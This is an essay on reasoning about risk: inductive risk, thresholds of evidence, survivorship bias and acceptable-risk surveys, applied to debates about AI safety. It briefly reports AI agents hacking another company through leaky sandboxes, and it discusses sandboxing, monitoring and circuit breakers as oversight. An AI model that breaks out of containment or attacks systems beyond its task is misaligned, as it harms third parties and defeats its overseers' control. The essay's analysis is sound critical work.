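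Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a similar case. The company believed that Claude Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released, meaning roughly that it behaved most as its developers intended. But the model was more capable than its predecessors, especially at software engineering and cybersecurity, and people gave it more autonomy. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models."

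Anthropic explained this with an analogy to mountaineering. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) quote this analogy in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* and object that clients choose to climb, whereas the public is more like the passengers on a plane, with AI as the engine. This is a fair point about consent, which matters to whether the risk is acceptable. But it doesn't affect Anthropic's reasoning about the size of the risk, because passengers are also in more danger if an airline responds to a better engine by flying into worse weather.

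### When the benefit is a reduction in another risk

Some benefits are themselves reductions in risk. At a 20% chance of harm, the lining causes an expected 10 cases of kidney disease. Suppose the old mains also let sewage seep into the water, and that lining them would prevent 15 equally serious illnesses. The council should then expect five fewer serious illnesses in the town with the lining than without it, but the chance that the lining damages kidneys is still 20%.

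The benefit is part of the total the council is trying to estimate, so the council should count it only once. If it subtracts the 15 prevented illnesses from the risk, it can't also list them as a benefit that makes the remaining risk worth taking.

The result also depends on what would happen without the lining. Suppose plumbers could prevent 12 of the 15 illnesses by sealing the worst joints. The lining would then prevent only three more illnesses than the repair while causing 10 expected cases, so it would make the town sicker. Likewise, a nuclear power station spares people coal smoke if it replaces a coal plant, but not if it replaces a wind farm. Anyone who defends a technology because it removes certain dangers should also say what else could remove them.

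LeCun used this kind of argument when The Hub asked him whether AI would help people who want to do harm. He replied that social media companies rely heavily on AI to take down violent content and terrorist propaganda. He also argued that good people are more numerous and better funded than bad ones, so they will have more powerful AI. Removing propaganda does reduce risk, but an estimate of the total risk must also include the attacks that AI makes easier, and defenders with more resources can still fail when an attacker needs to succeed only once. Better content filters also would not make an AI system less likely to cause harm that nobody intended.

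### When a restriction costs too much to work

The cost of restricting a technology can be good evidence about what people will do if someone tries. Suppose that an unguarded machine seriously injures somebody in 10% of the factories that use it. A cheap guard would lower this to 2%, and an elaborate guard that halves production would lower it to 1%. If the law requires the cheap guard, 95% of owners install it. If it requires the elaborate one, only half do and the others leave the machine unguarded. The injury rates are then

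cheap guard: 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%

elaborate guard: 0.50 × 1% + 0.50 × 10% = 5.5%

The stricter rule leads to more than twice as many injuries. A ban could lead to even more. If only 30% of owners obey it, and the rest move their machines into back rooms where the injury rate is 15%, the overall rate is 10.5%, slightly higher than with no rule. A restriction can also be so expensive that legislators never pass it, and then nobody gets even the cheap guard.

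*AI as Normal Technology* makes a prediction of this sort about requiring a human to approve every decision an AI system makes. According to the essay, checking every decision would remove most of the advantage of automation, so the human would usually approve decisions without really reading them, or a less safe competitor would win the customers. The essay recommends less burdensome kinds of oversight, such as audits, monitoring that alerts a human when the system behaves unexpectedly, and "circuit breakers" that stop the system automatically.

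Anyone who argues this way should give evidence of how people will behave, not just of how much they would dislike the rule. Drivers dislike speed cameras but still slow down for them. Inspections, fines, or a better design that makes the elaborate guard cheaper can also change how many owners comply. A factory owner's prediction that owners will break the law deserves some suspicion too, since he is one of the people who will decide whether they do.

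The cost of a rule doesn't change how dangerous an unguarded machine is. If the cost will make people evade the rule, more injuries are likely. That is a reason to look for a cheaper rule, though people often cite the cost to play down the danger.

### The record of past technologies

People who doubt that AI is dangerous often point out that earlier technologies also frightened people and turned out well. LeCun made this argument in Toronto in June 2023, at the Munk Debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat. He said that Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once feared passengers couldn't breathe on a train going 50 km/h. The same year, the investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument about fire.

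A few examples like these are almost worthless as evidence. Someone who looks for a foolish fear will find one whether most fears about technology are foolish or most are justified, so finding one has a likelihood ratio of about one. People who worry about AI sometimes make the same mistake when they cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the possibility of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example is a good reason not to be certain that something is impossible, but it does not make any particular thing likely.

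The argument is much better if it relies on a count of past cases. If people had seriously warned about 1,000 technologies, and 950 of them had done little harm, it would be reasonable to start with a low estimate of the next one's risk and to ask for specific evidence before raising it. Similarly, a doctor who has seen hundreds of harmless headaches doesn't assume the next one is a brain tumour.

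Such a count is easy to get wrong because the technologies that come to mind are mostly those still in use, such as writing, printing and trains, rather than abandoned ones such as passenger airships and leaded petrol. This is survivorship bias, which means judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Suppose people had warned about 100 technologies, of which 60 turned out well and 40 did serious harm. Today people still use 54 of the good ones but only 6 of the harmful ones. Someone who counts only the technologies still in use will find that 54 out of 60, or 90%, turned out well, though the true figure is 60%.

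Survivorship bias doesn't show that AI is dangerous, or even that most warnings were right. A critic who lists only tobacco, lead and asbestos has also made a biased selection. A fairer sample would include only warnings made before the outcomes were known, and would cover technologies that people later abandoned. It would still be hard to decide which technologies are similar enough to AI to include. In the debate, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, argued that AI is unusual because it may be able to design improved copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers 50 years earlier.

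Even a fair count would have two limitations. Many technologies turned out well because people took the warnings seriously and spent a lot of money making them safe, as LeCun himself says of jet engines. So the record is evidence about what happens when people take precautions, and citing it as a reason not to take them would be a mistake. The record also can't contain a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write it down. It could contain smaller disasters and near misses, which are better evidence about that kind of danger.

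### Whether anyone would build an unsafe system

LeCun's other argument is about what developers will do. At a press event in Paris in June 2023, he said that "if you realize it’s not safe, you just don’t build it" (Fortune, 2023). He identified people who could prevent the bad outcome and gave reasons to think they would. Appeals to consequences, which his argument resembles, leave this out.

LeCun told The Hub that superintelligent machines will not appear by accident, because people have to build them and will do so gradually. He said developers will begin with systems considerably less intelligent than humans and run them in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment where they can switch a system off. He also argued that customers will not want dangerous machines, so only people with bad intentions have an incentive to make them. His example was nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which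 people seriously considered in the 1950s and then gave up as too dangerous. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that putting a thousand people on an untested transatlantic jet would have been stupid, and that airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering.

*AI as Normal Technology* offers some evidence for a more cautious version, in which market forces provide most of the pressure for safety and regulation provides the rest. It argues that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to make business sense, and compares companies that developed self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, had the best safety outcomes and did well. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety.

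This is a small sample, and regulators who could take away a company's licence deserve part of the credit. More importantly, Cruise and Uber did build systems that were not safe enough, and faced the consequences afterwards. That is an acceptable way to learn if the accidents are small. The essay itself acknowledges that the prospect of eventual bankruptcy is little comfort if a company is powerful enough, because "it might take down civilization with it."

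LeCun's examples are nuclear cars, which were dangerous and were abandoned, and writing and trains, which were safe and were kept. He leaves out dangerous technologies that companies sold anyway, such as cigarettes and leaded petrol, though these are the cases that would show whether his prediction is reliable. And if people were right to fear nuclear cars, then that fear is one of the justified warnings that his argument from past technologies ignores.

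The prediction holds only if developers notice the danger in time and then stop. Suppose that 40 out of 100 possible designs are dangerous. Developers recognise 30 of them as dangerous and abandon 24 of those, but build all 60 safe ones. Of the 76 systems they build, 16, or about 21%, are dangerous. This is much lower than 40%, so LeCun is right that developers' caution is a reason to lower the estimate, but it is still far from zero. The risk also depends on the number of developers. In this example, a dangerous design has a 60% chance of being abandoned. If five companies could each build it and decided independently, the chance that all five would refrain is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The companies could improve on this by sharing what they find.

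LeCun has sometimes left no room for such failures. *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* quotes him as writing that, at worst, nobody will work out how to make the systems safe and so nobody will deploy them. One reader replied that "we will be able to see the threat and we will stop" is a different claim from "there is no threat". The reader thought the real disagreement was about how much warning there would be and how reliably companies like Meta would stop. This seems right, and evidence could help answer both questions.

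Bengio made a related point in the Munk Debate. According to *Munk Debate on AI*, notes on the event, he told LeCun that proposing solutions to the safety problem meant admitting there was a problem. LeCun could accept this and still be optimistic, as an engineer can admit that bridges might collapse and be confident in his own. But LeCun was more confident than his evidence justified. He told The Hub that he wasn't worried because he had a potential solution, though he had also said that nobody had built it and "we don't know if it works."

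In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident is some evidence about how cautious developers are. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked of them, and he blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right about the cause. But in 2023 the sandbox was one of his reasons for expecting developers to keep AI safe, and now a leading developer had failed to build a good one. If the incident was preventable, it is stronger evidence that developers do not always prevent what they could.

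He could reasonably answer that engineers learn from failures like this one, as they did with jet engines, and that the attack did not destroy the world. He would then be predicting that developers stop or repair unsafe systems after small accidents and before large ones. That prediction gives developers a strong reason to look for small failures and report them, because they can't refuse to build something unsafe until they know it is unsafe. It also suggests that a law against deploying systems known to be unsafe would burden careful developers very little, since they would already be obeying it.

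## How the cost of error sets the evidence required

A developer who refuses to build anything unsafe still has to decide how much evidence of safety is enough. A council that thinks a lining is 60% likely to be harmful faces a similar decision about whether to ban it now or wait for a second test. Either choice carries inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

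The best-known argument about inductive risk has four steps. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasoned as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
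4. To judge how bad a mistake would be is to make a value judgement, so scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner wrote that we would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. We would not need to be as sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He also wanted to know how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

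Rudner thought the usual arguments that science involves values were too weak. One is that scientists choose topics they care about, but they do so before the research begins. Another is that scientists have biases, but an ideal scientist would keep these out of the work. His own argument applies even to the ideal scientist, because someone who weighs evidence without bias still has to decide when there is enough of it.

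### Calculating the threshold

Rudner gave no formula for how sure one must be, but one follows from a standard decision rule. Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) illustrates the rule with a man deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. The man should multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, add up the products for each option, and choose the option with the higher total.

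Let p be the probability that a technology is dangerous. Let B be the loss from wrongly rejecting a safe technology, which is mostly the benefits people go without, and let L be the loss from wrongly accepting a dangerous one. Both losses are relative to the right decision, so a right decision loses nothing. The expected losses are

accepting: p × L

rejecting: (1 − p) × B

Accepting is better if p × L is less than (1 − p) × B. Adding p × B to both sides gives p × (B + L) < B, and therefore

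p < B / (B + L)

If B is 1 and L is 99, people should treat the technology as safe only if the chance of danger is below 1%. If the benefits double, so that B is 2, the threshold rises to 2/101, or about 2%. A technology with a 1.5% chance of being dangerous would then pass instead of failing, even though that chance hasn't changed.

The threshold also determines how much testing the council needs. The council began with a 20% chance that the lining was harmful. A negative laboratory test would lower this to about 3%, which is still above the 1% threshold. A second negative test, if its errors were independent of the first test's, would lower the chance to about 0.3%, and the council could go ahead. If B were 4 instead of 1, the threshold would be about 3.9% and one negative test would be enough, so a larger benefit can justify less testing.

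The formula assumes that the council has to decide now. Suppose it has one negative result and could pay for a second test before deciding. With B at 1 and L at 99, rejecting the lining immediately has an expected loss of about 0.97. If the council ran the test and followed the result, it would accept a harmful lining 0.3% of the time and reject a harmless one about 15% of the time, for an expected loss of about 0.43. The test would therefore be worth up to about 0.54, more than half of what the town loses by giving up a harmless lining. People who disagree about the right threshold may still agree that the council should run a cheap test first.

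Councillors who accept the formula can still disagree about B and L, since they may weigh illness against money differently. The formula also applies only when people are uncertain whether a danger exists. If everyone knows how many people a technology will harm, more evidence won't help, and they have to decide whether that harm is acceptable.

### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first step. He thought that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and let other people decide what to do about them.

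His main example is a laboratory that tests a batch of polio vaccine for active virus. A doctor might give the vaccine to children, or a vet might give it to pet monkeys. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the batch contains active virus, and that the doctor should tolerate at most 0.1% while the vet can tolerate 5%. If the laboratory accepts the batch as clean, it endangers children. If it applies the doctor's standard and rejects the batch, it denies the monkeys a vaccine that is safe enough for them. If it reports the 2% chance instead, the doctor can reject the batch and the vet can use it.

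Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who says the probability is 2% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 2%, and has had to decide that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. Heather Douglas, a philosopher who defends Rudner's conclusion, objected that the scientist would then need a probability for the 2%, another for that probability, and so on without end.

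Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, replied that the series is short in practice. A scientist can check how reliable the 2% is, then the statistical assumptions behind it, then how the laboratory ran the experiment. After that there is usually nothing further to check, and the scientist can assign a probability that the experiment was sound without accepting that it was.

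Jeffrey seems right that a person can have a degree of confidence without accepting a theory about that confidence, as a skater does when he would bet four to one that the ice will hold. But somebody has to choose a published figure. If the evidence would support anything from 1% to 4%, a laboratory that prints "2%" has made a choice that may determine whether children receive the vaccine. If it printed the whole range instead, someone would still have to choose the ends.

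The dispute is partly about whether the scientists in question are ideal or real. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, argues that an ideal scientist who handled probabilities perfectly would not have to make such value judgements. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that real scientists who advise governments have to make them for practical reasons. For example, if an agency's form has only the boxes "low", "medium" and "high", an adviser who thinks the risk lies near the border between two boxes has to consider what officials will do with each answer.

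Scientists can often avoid the boxes by making their advice conditional. Henschen borrows an example from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, in which seismologists are 95% sure that no large earthquake will strike in the next few days. They should give conditional advice rather than an all-clear, telling residents to leave if being at home during an earthquake would be at least 20 times as bad for them as leaving unnecessarily. (The threshold formula gives 19 because L is the loss from being at home minus the loss from leaving.) Residents can then apply their own values to the scientists' estimate. A frail man who would find the journey dangerous might reasonably stay while his neighbours go.

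Jeffrey admitted that his view does not match ordinary science. Textbooks on electrodynamics present Maxwell's equations as laws and attach no probabilities to them.

### Believing a hypothesis and acting on it

The philosopher Isaac Levi disagreed with both Rudner and Jeffrey. His 1960 paper, reprinted as *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984), argues that scientists do accept hypotheses but can keep their own preferences out of the decision.

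Levi's main point was that accepting a hypothesis is not the same as deciding to act on it. *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (Audi, 1982) quotes him as saying that a person can accept a hypothesis "without having a practical objective". An astronomer may accept that a distant star has planets without having any plans that depend on it. Levi agreed that scientists need some minimum probability before they accept a hypothesis, but he thought this minimum could reflect how cautious they are in searching for truth, without reference to practical consequences such as lost money or illness.

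Audi applied the distinction to Rudner's drug. A scientist might accept that the drug is not toxic but believe that the evidence is only just sufficient, and therefore oppose giving it to the public. The same scientist might take the drug if the alternative was death. The scientist's beliefs about the drug are the same in both situations, but the consequences of being wrong are different.

The threshold formula supports Levi here. If a drought made rejecting a harmless lining three times as bad as accepting a harmful one, the threshold would be 75%. The council should then install a lining that had a 70% chance of being harmful. This could be the right decision, but it would be absurd for the council to say it had accepted the lining as harmless. People can use the formula to decide when to act as they would if a technology were safe. If they then say they have found the technology to be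 safe, they make a false claim about its risk.

Audi also described a difficulty for anyone who accepts hypotheses above a fixed probability. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone who accepts whatever is at least 99.9% probable will accept that each ticket will lose, while knowing that one of them will win. Similarly, an agency that approves 1,000 chemicals, each with a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, and records them all as "safe" may forget that one of them is probably dangerous. It would do better to record the probabilities and watch for any chemical that proves dangerous.

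Levi's distinction is less helpful when a scientist speaks in public. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, pointed out that people treat scientists as authorities, so what scientists affirm has effects. A toxicologist may privately believe that a chemical is harmless without acting on that belief, but when she tells a regulator, she can expect the regulator to act. Douglas concluded that she has the same responsibility as anyone else for what predictably follows if she is wrong.

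### Three readings of the same rat livers

Douglas also argued that scientists take inductive risks long before they announce a conclusion. Her case is dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1978 the toxicologist Richard Kociba and his colleagues at Dow Chemical published a study in which they had given rats dioxin for two years. Regulators relied heavily on slides of the female rats' livers. In 1980 Robert Squire re-examined the slides for the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 a panel of seven pathologists did so at the request of the paper industry. They counted the following numbers of rats with liver tumours:

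| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

In all three readings, rats on the two higher doses had significantly more tumours than undosed rats. The pathologists therefore agreed that these doses were harmful, but not on how harmful. The share of rats with tumours was higher at the 10-nanogram dose than among undosed rats by about 30 percentage points in the 1978 reading, 35 in 1980 and 16 in 1990. After the 1990 reading, Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

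The counts do not show that anybody's values caused the differences. The 1990 panel used a newer system for classifying liver abnormalities, which might explain some of the change. But some slides were hard to classify even with the new system, and the seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote.

A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will miss some tumours, and the public may get too little protection, while one who calls them all cancerous will count some tumours that don't exist, and industry may have to pay for unnecessary rules. Douglas argued that a pathologist should consider which mistake would be worse. Normally the laboratory could reduce the problem by hiding which rats had received dioxin, so that any overcounting or undercounting would affect all the groups. That did not fully work here, because the higher doses had damaged the livers in other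 ways that the pathologists could see.

Scientists also disagreed about the lowest dose. In every reading, the rats on 1 nanogram had a slightly lower tumour rate than the undosed rats. Some inferred that dioxin causes no cancer below a certain dose. Others replied that the study was too small to tell. If the dose caused cancer in an extra 1% of rats, a group of 50 would have an average of half an extra case, which no one could detect. But a regulator responsible for millions of people has to worry about effects of that size. A larger study would help, though one with only 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

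Countries that assumed dioxin has a safe dose allowed roughly 100 times as much of it in the environment as countries that did not. Levi's approach, as Henschen describes it, would have been useful here. Levi proposed that when a test finds no significant effect, scientists should suspend judgement and not accept that there is no effect. Regulators must still set a limit, but they can make it strict or lenient without telling the public that the question of a safe dose is scientifically settled.

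### Does this let in wishful thinking?

Douglas tried to let values influence judgments such as a pathologist's reading of a slide without letting a company declare its product safe because safety would be profitable. She distinguished two roles for values. A value has a direct role when it is itself a reason for a choice, as when researchers refuse to experiment on people without their consent because that would be wrong. It has an indirect role when it helps someone decide how much uncertainty to tolerate. She allowed values only the indirect role in deciding what is true, noting that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" remains a bad argument.

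The council may therefore consider the $3 million when deciding how many negative tests to demand for the lining, but nobody may count the money as another negative test. One way to tell these two roles apart is to look at cases where the evidence is strong. Douglas wrote that the consequences of being wrong hardly matter when scientists have almost no chance of being wrong. A pathologist who worries about overregulation may therefore call a doubtful slide harmless, but not an obvious tumour. If he calls the obvious tumour harmless too, he is treating his worry as evidence.

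That check does not help with borderline slides, because a pathologist who honestly thinks overregulation is the worse mistake and one who just wants the company to win may mark every doubtful slide the same way. The distinction also does not prevent people from choosing a threshold to suit themselves. Suppose a councillor who supports the lining learns that the chance of harm is 3%. With B at 1 and L at 99, the lining fails. He then decides that he underestimated the benefits and raises B to 4, and the lining passes. He can truthfully say that he used the benefits only to set the threshold, but he still reasoned backwards from the answer he wanted.

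Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that Douglas's distinction fails and that using social values to set standards of evidence leads to wishful thinking. They also argue that this use of values makes disagreements harder to resolve, since scientists who disagree about the evidence can look for more, but people who disagree about values may have no shared way to settle the matter. In their view, science's own standards are enough to decide what scientists should accept.

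Their worry about wishful thinking is justified, but scientists who leave values out still have to choose a threshold. A scientist who always uses the customary 5% significance level, which allows a false alarm in one out of twenty tests when there is no effect, has also chosen how to trade false alarms against missed dangers. One advantage of the custom is that scientists adopted it before seeing any particular test's results. The council could get the same protection by writing down B, L and the threshold before the laboratory reports. A councillor who later wants to change them should have to explain what he has learned about the benefits or the harms.

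Publishing the probability separately from the decision would also help. Mayo (1988) describes how new staff at the Environmental Protection Agency reassessed the hazard data on formaldehyde after the Reagan administration took office in 1981. They erased the highest risk estimates and gave less emphasis to studies that had found cancer in rats. They may have had scientific objections to those estimates. But if they only thought the agency should demand stronger evidence before regulating, they could have said so and left the estimates in the record.

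### Whether the stakes affect what a person knows

Some philosophers, including Jason Stanley, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, go further than Rudner and hold that how bad a mistake would be can affect whether a person knows something. This view is called pragmatic encroachment, and Uygun Tunç and Tunç regard the argument from inductive risk as an application of it to science.

Anna and Ben both remember reading a month ago that a brand of biscuits contains no nuts, and each is 98% sure of it. Anna's guest dislikes nuts, and it seems natural to say that Anna knows the biscuits are fine. Ben's guest could die from eating a nut, and many people would say that Ben doesn't know the biscuits are fine and should check the packet. If they are right, Anna knows something Ben doesn't, even though both have the same memory of the label.

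Someone who denies that knowledge depends on the stakes can still explain the cases. Perhaps Anna and Ben both know, or neither does, and Ben should check the packet simply because a 2% chance of killing his guest is far too high. This explanation seems simpler, and it leads to the same conclusion about what Ben should do.

Who is right matters little for risk claims, because the chance of nuts is 2% in both kitchens. The stakes only affect how much evidence Ben needs. They do not give him a practical reason to believe that the biscuits contain nuts, because they do not make that belief useful to him.

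However, pragmatic encroachment makes "we know it is safe" a poor way to report a risk. Suppose a laboratory gives the same report on the lining to a man who will drink the water and a man who will wash lorries with it. On this view, the second man might know that the lining is harmless while the first does not, so an official who told both "you know it is harmless" might be right about only one. And if large benefits could lower the standard for knowledge, a councillor might come to know that the lining is harmless because the price of water had gone up. A defender could avoid this second problem by holding that stakes can only raise the standard. An official can avoid both problems by reporting the probability that the lining is harmless.

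### Separating the assessors from the managers

In 1983, a committee of the U.S. National Research Council separated risk assessment from risk management. One good reason to do this is that the same concern can otherwise affect a decision twice. Suppose a toxicologist who fears overregulation lowers her estimate of the danger from 4% to 2%. A manager who shares her fear sets a lenient threshold of 3%, takes her estimate at face value, and approves the product. If she had reported 4%, he would have rejected it, even with his lenient threshold.

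Critics object that nobody can assess a risk without making value choices. Douglas's 1998 dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, concludes from the dioxin studies that risk assessment cannot claim to be free of values and that the regulatory process should change to reflect this. Brian MacGillivray, among others, has defended value-free assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright replied to him in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2019) that research involves unavoidable trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. With a fixed number of rats, for example, a test that misses fewer dangers will also raise more false alarms, and statistics alone cannot determine which mistake is worse.

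The critics are right that assessors have to make such choices, but assessors can often show managers how much depends on them. Henschen suggests reporting upper and lower bounds when slides are hard to classify. A pathologist could count the tumours with all the borderline slides included, then again with all of them left out. If both counts would justify the same rule, nobody has to settle how to classify those slides. Otherwise, the manager can see that the decision depends on them and choose openly how to treat them.

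Henschen also argues, against Douglas, that errors at each stage of a study add to the uncertainty of the final result, so officials can take them into account at the end. This works only if the assessors can estimate those errors and remember to report them. A study with ten separate choices, each with two reasonable options, could produce 1,024 different results, which is too many for officials to read.

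Assessors therefore need rules for most of these choices, such as how to classify a borderline slide or what to assume about doses too small to test. A regulator can set the rules in public before a study begins, with advice from scientists and the people each kind of mistake would harm. A company that dislikes a rule would then have to argue against it before knowing whether it will help or hurt its product.

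## How much risk a benefit can justify

Once assessors have estimated a risk, someone has to decide whether it is worth taking, and the benefits matter as much to that decision as the danger does.

Suppose a medicines regulator receives applications for a cancer drug and a cold remedy. Trials show that each fatally damages the liver in about 2% of the people who take it. Of every 1,000 people with the cancer, 300 would be alive after five years without the drug and 500 with it, even after subtracting the 20 it kills. The cold remedy shortens a cold by two days, but it would also kill 20 of every 1,000 people who took it. The regulator approves the cancer drug and refuses the cold remedy, and nearly everyone would agree with both decisions.

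William Lowrance, whose definition makes a thing safe if people judge its risks acceptable, could call the cancer drug safe and the cold remedy unsafe, though they are equally poisonous. That is a workable way to talk, but it invites this argument:

1. The regulator has found that the cancer drug is safe.
2. A safe drug hardly ever kills anyone.
3. Therefore the cancer drug hardly ever kills anyone.

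The argument seems to work only because "safe" changes its meaning halfway through. If it means "acceptable", the second premise is false, since an acceptable drug may kill quite often. If it means "unlikely to do harm", the first premise is false, since the regulator did not find that. A doctor who accepted the argument might prescribe the drug for a harmless growth.

One way to catch the slip is to change the benefit and see what else changes. If a rival company invents a drug that saves just as many cancer patients without harming their livers, the old drug is no longer acceptable, though it still kills 2% of the people who take it. If a new cold virus starts killing 10% of the people who catch it, and the remedy cures them, the regulator might approve the remedy within a week, though it too still kills 2% of the people who take it.

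### What society has put up with

Such decisions would be easier if regulators knew how much risk people will accept for a given benefit. In *Social benefit versus technological risk*, the American engineer Chauncey Starr (1969) looked for an answer in accident statistics. He argued that society had reached acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and accidental deaths by trial, error and correction. If that is right, the death rate of a familiar technology shows roughly what people will tolerate. Starr estimated that conventional electricity killed four people a year for each million-kilowatt power station, and used this figure as a yardstick for nuclear power. He counted only deaths, but saw this as a first step towards counting disabilities and other harms.

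Starr treated "involuntary" activities separately from those people choose. A skier can weigh the danger against her own enjoyment and decide not to go. Someone who lives downwind of a power station can't easily avoid its smoke, and most of the electricity may go to other people. So it would be reasonable to demand a lower risk from the power station even if both activities produced the same total benefit.

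Starr's method is weakest in assuming that people have accepted every risk they have put up with. They may not know about a danger, or may be unable to do anything about it. Even a perfect measure of how much risk people accept would not show how risky a technology is. If people do accept four deaths a year from a power station, a nuclear plant that kills three is acceptable by that standard, but engineers still have to find out whether it kills three or thirty.

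### What people say they would accept

A more direct method is to ask people. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published a study of 76 people, who were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Some rated the benefits to society of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, and others rated the risk of death. All of them then said whether each activity's present risk was about right, and if not, how many times safer it should be or how many times riskier it could be.

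This study's summary reports little systematic relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study in *What makes risk acceptable?*, found no significant relationship, and described this as consistent with the original. Yet later writers often cite the study for a finding that people see riskier activities as less beneficial. Efendic (2021), in *Risky therefore not beneficial*, cites it for a negative relationship that puzzled researchers for a long time.

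The 1978 study did find that *acceptable* risk was somewhat higher for more beneficial activities. The researchers calculated acceptable risk by dividing each activity's perceived risk by the number of times safer people wanted it to be. Its correlation with benefit was 0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be none. This is roughly what one would expect if people weigh benefits against risks, although the relationship was weak.

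Fox-Glassman and Weber did not replicate this result. In 2013, they recruited 75 Americans online to rate the same 30 activities. The correlations between benefit and acceptable risk were −0.19 and −0.12, too small to distinguish from zero. The sample was small, and participants may have answered carelessly because the task took about an hour and a half and paid $3.

Another problem with the measure is that it starts from the risk people think an activity has now, so a dangerous activity that nobody wants to restrict gets a high score. Participants gave handguns the highest risk rating, 77, but few asked for much less risk, so the acceptable risk came out at 68. The figure for vaccinations was 12, although participants rated them far more beneficial. It would be absurd to conclude that participants thought vaccines should be over five times safer than guns.

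The instructions to participants defined a risk as acceptable if greater safety would not justify restricting or changing the activity. On that definition, a cheap new safety catch could make the present risk from handguns unacceptable, even if deaths had not increased.

### Why the studies disagree

A registered replication, in which reviewers approve the plan before anyone collects data, might have settled what people believe about risk and benefit. Chambers (2022) announced the acceptance of such a plan in *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*, though one of the plan's reviewers described the 1978 study as having found an inverse correlation. The results appear in a Hong Kong master's thesis, *Revisiting and updating the risk-benefit link* (Frank, 2022). Risk and benefit ratings correlated at −0.63 when different people rated the two and −0.69 when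 the same people rated both. Frank called this analysis exploratory, and it covered only 18 items.

The choice of items can make a large difference. These are some of the average ratings from Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants:

| Activity or technology | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 13 | 56 |
| Handguns | 26 | 77 |
| Vaccinations | 70 | 20 |
| Prescription antibiotics | 62 | 20 |
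| Food colouring | 17 | 17 |
| Spray cans | 18 | 23 |
| Firefighting | 59 | 56 |
| Nuclear power | 58 | 64 |

The relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit depends on which activities are compared. Among smoking, handguns, vaccinations and antibiotics, people tend to see the riskier ones as less beneficial. Among food colouring, spray cans, firefighting and nuclear power, they tend to see the riskier ones as more beneficial. Across all eight, there is almost no relationship. Frank dropped many of the original activities and added several related to the Covid-19 pandemic, so the change of list may explain part of the difference in results.

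Researchers can also compare different people's ratings of one activity. Among 349 people who rated both risk and benefit in Frank's study, those who thought Covid-19 vaccines were riskier also tended to think them less beneficial, with a correlation of −0.62. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, asked 382 people to rate 24 activities and found a very strong inverse relationship between risk and benefit in individuals' answers. This relationship can exist even if risk and benefit are unrelated across activities. One explanation psychologists have offered is that people who like an activity rate its benefit higher and its risk lower. People could agree that firefighting is both useful and dangerous, while those who like fire brigades more rate it as slightly more useful and slightly less dangerous than others do.

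None of these surveys gives regulators a figure for how much risk a given benefit justifies, so economists and philosophers who want one for AI have had to derive it from assumptions.

### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how long humanity should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined a planner who chooses for the whole world. The simplest version of his model has four inputs:

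- the growth that the AI brings, which Jones set at 10% a year;
- the chance that it ends the world, which he set at 1% a year and then at 2%, calling both figures "completely made up";
- the value of a year of life, which in the United States is about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year;
- how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer.

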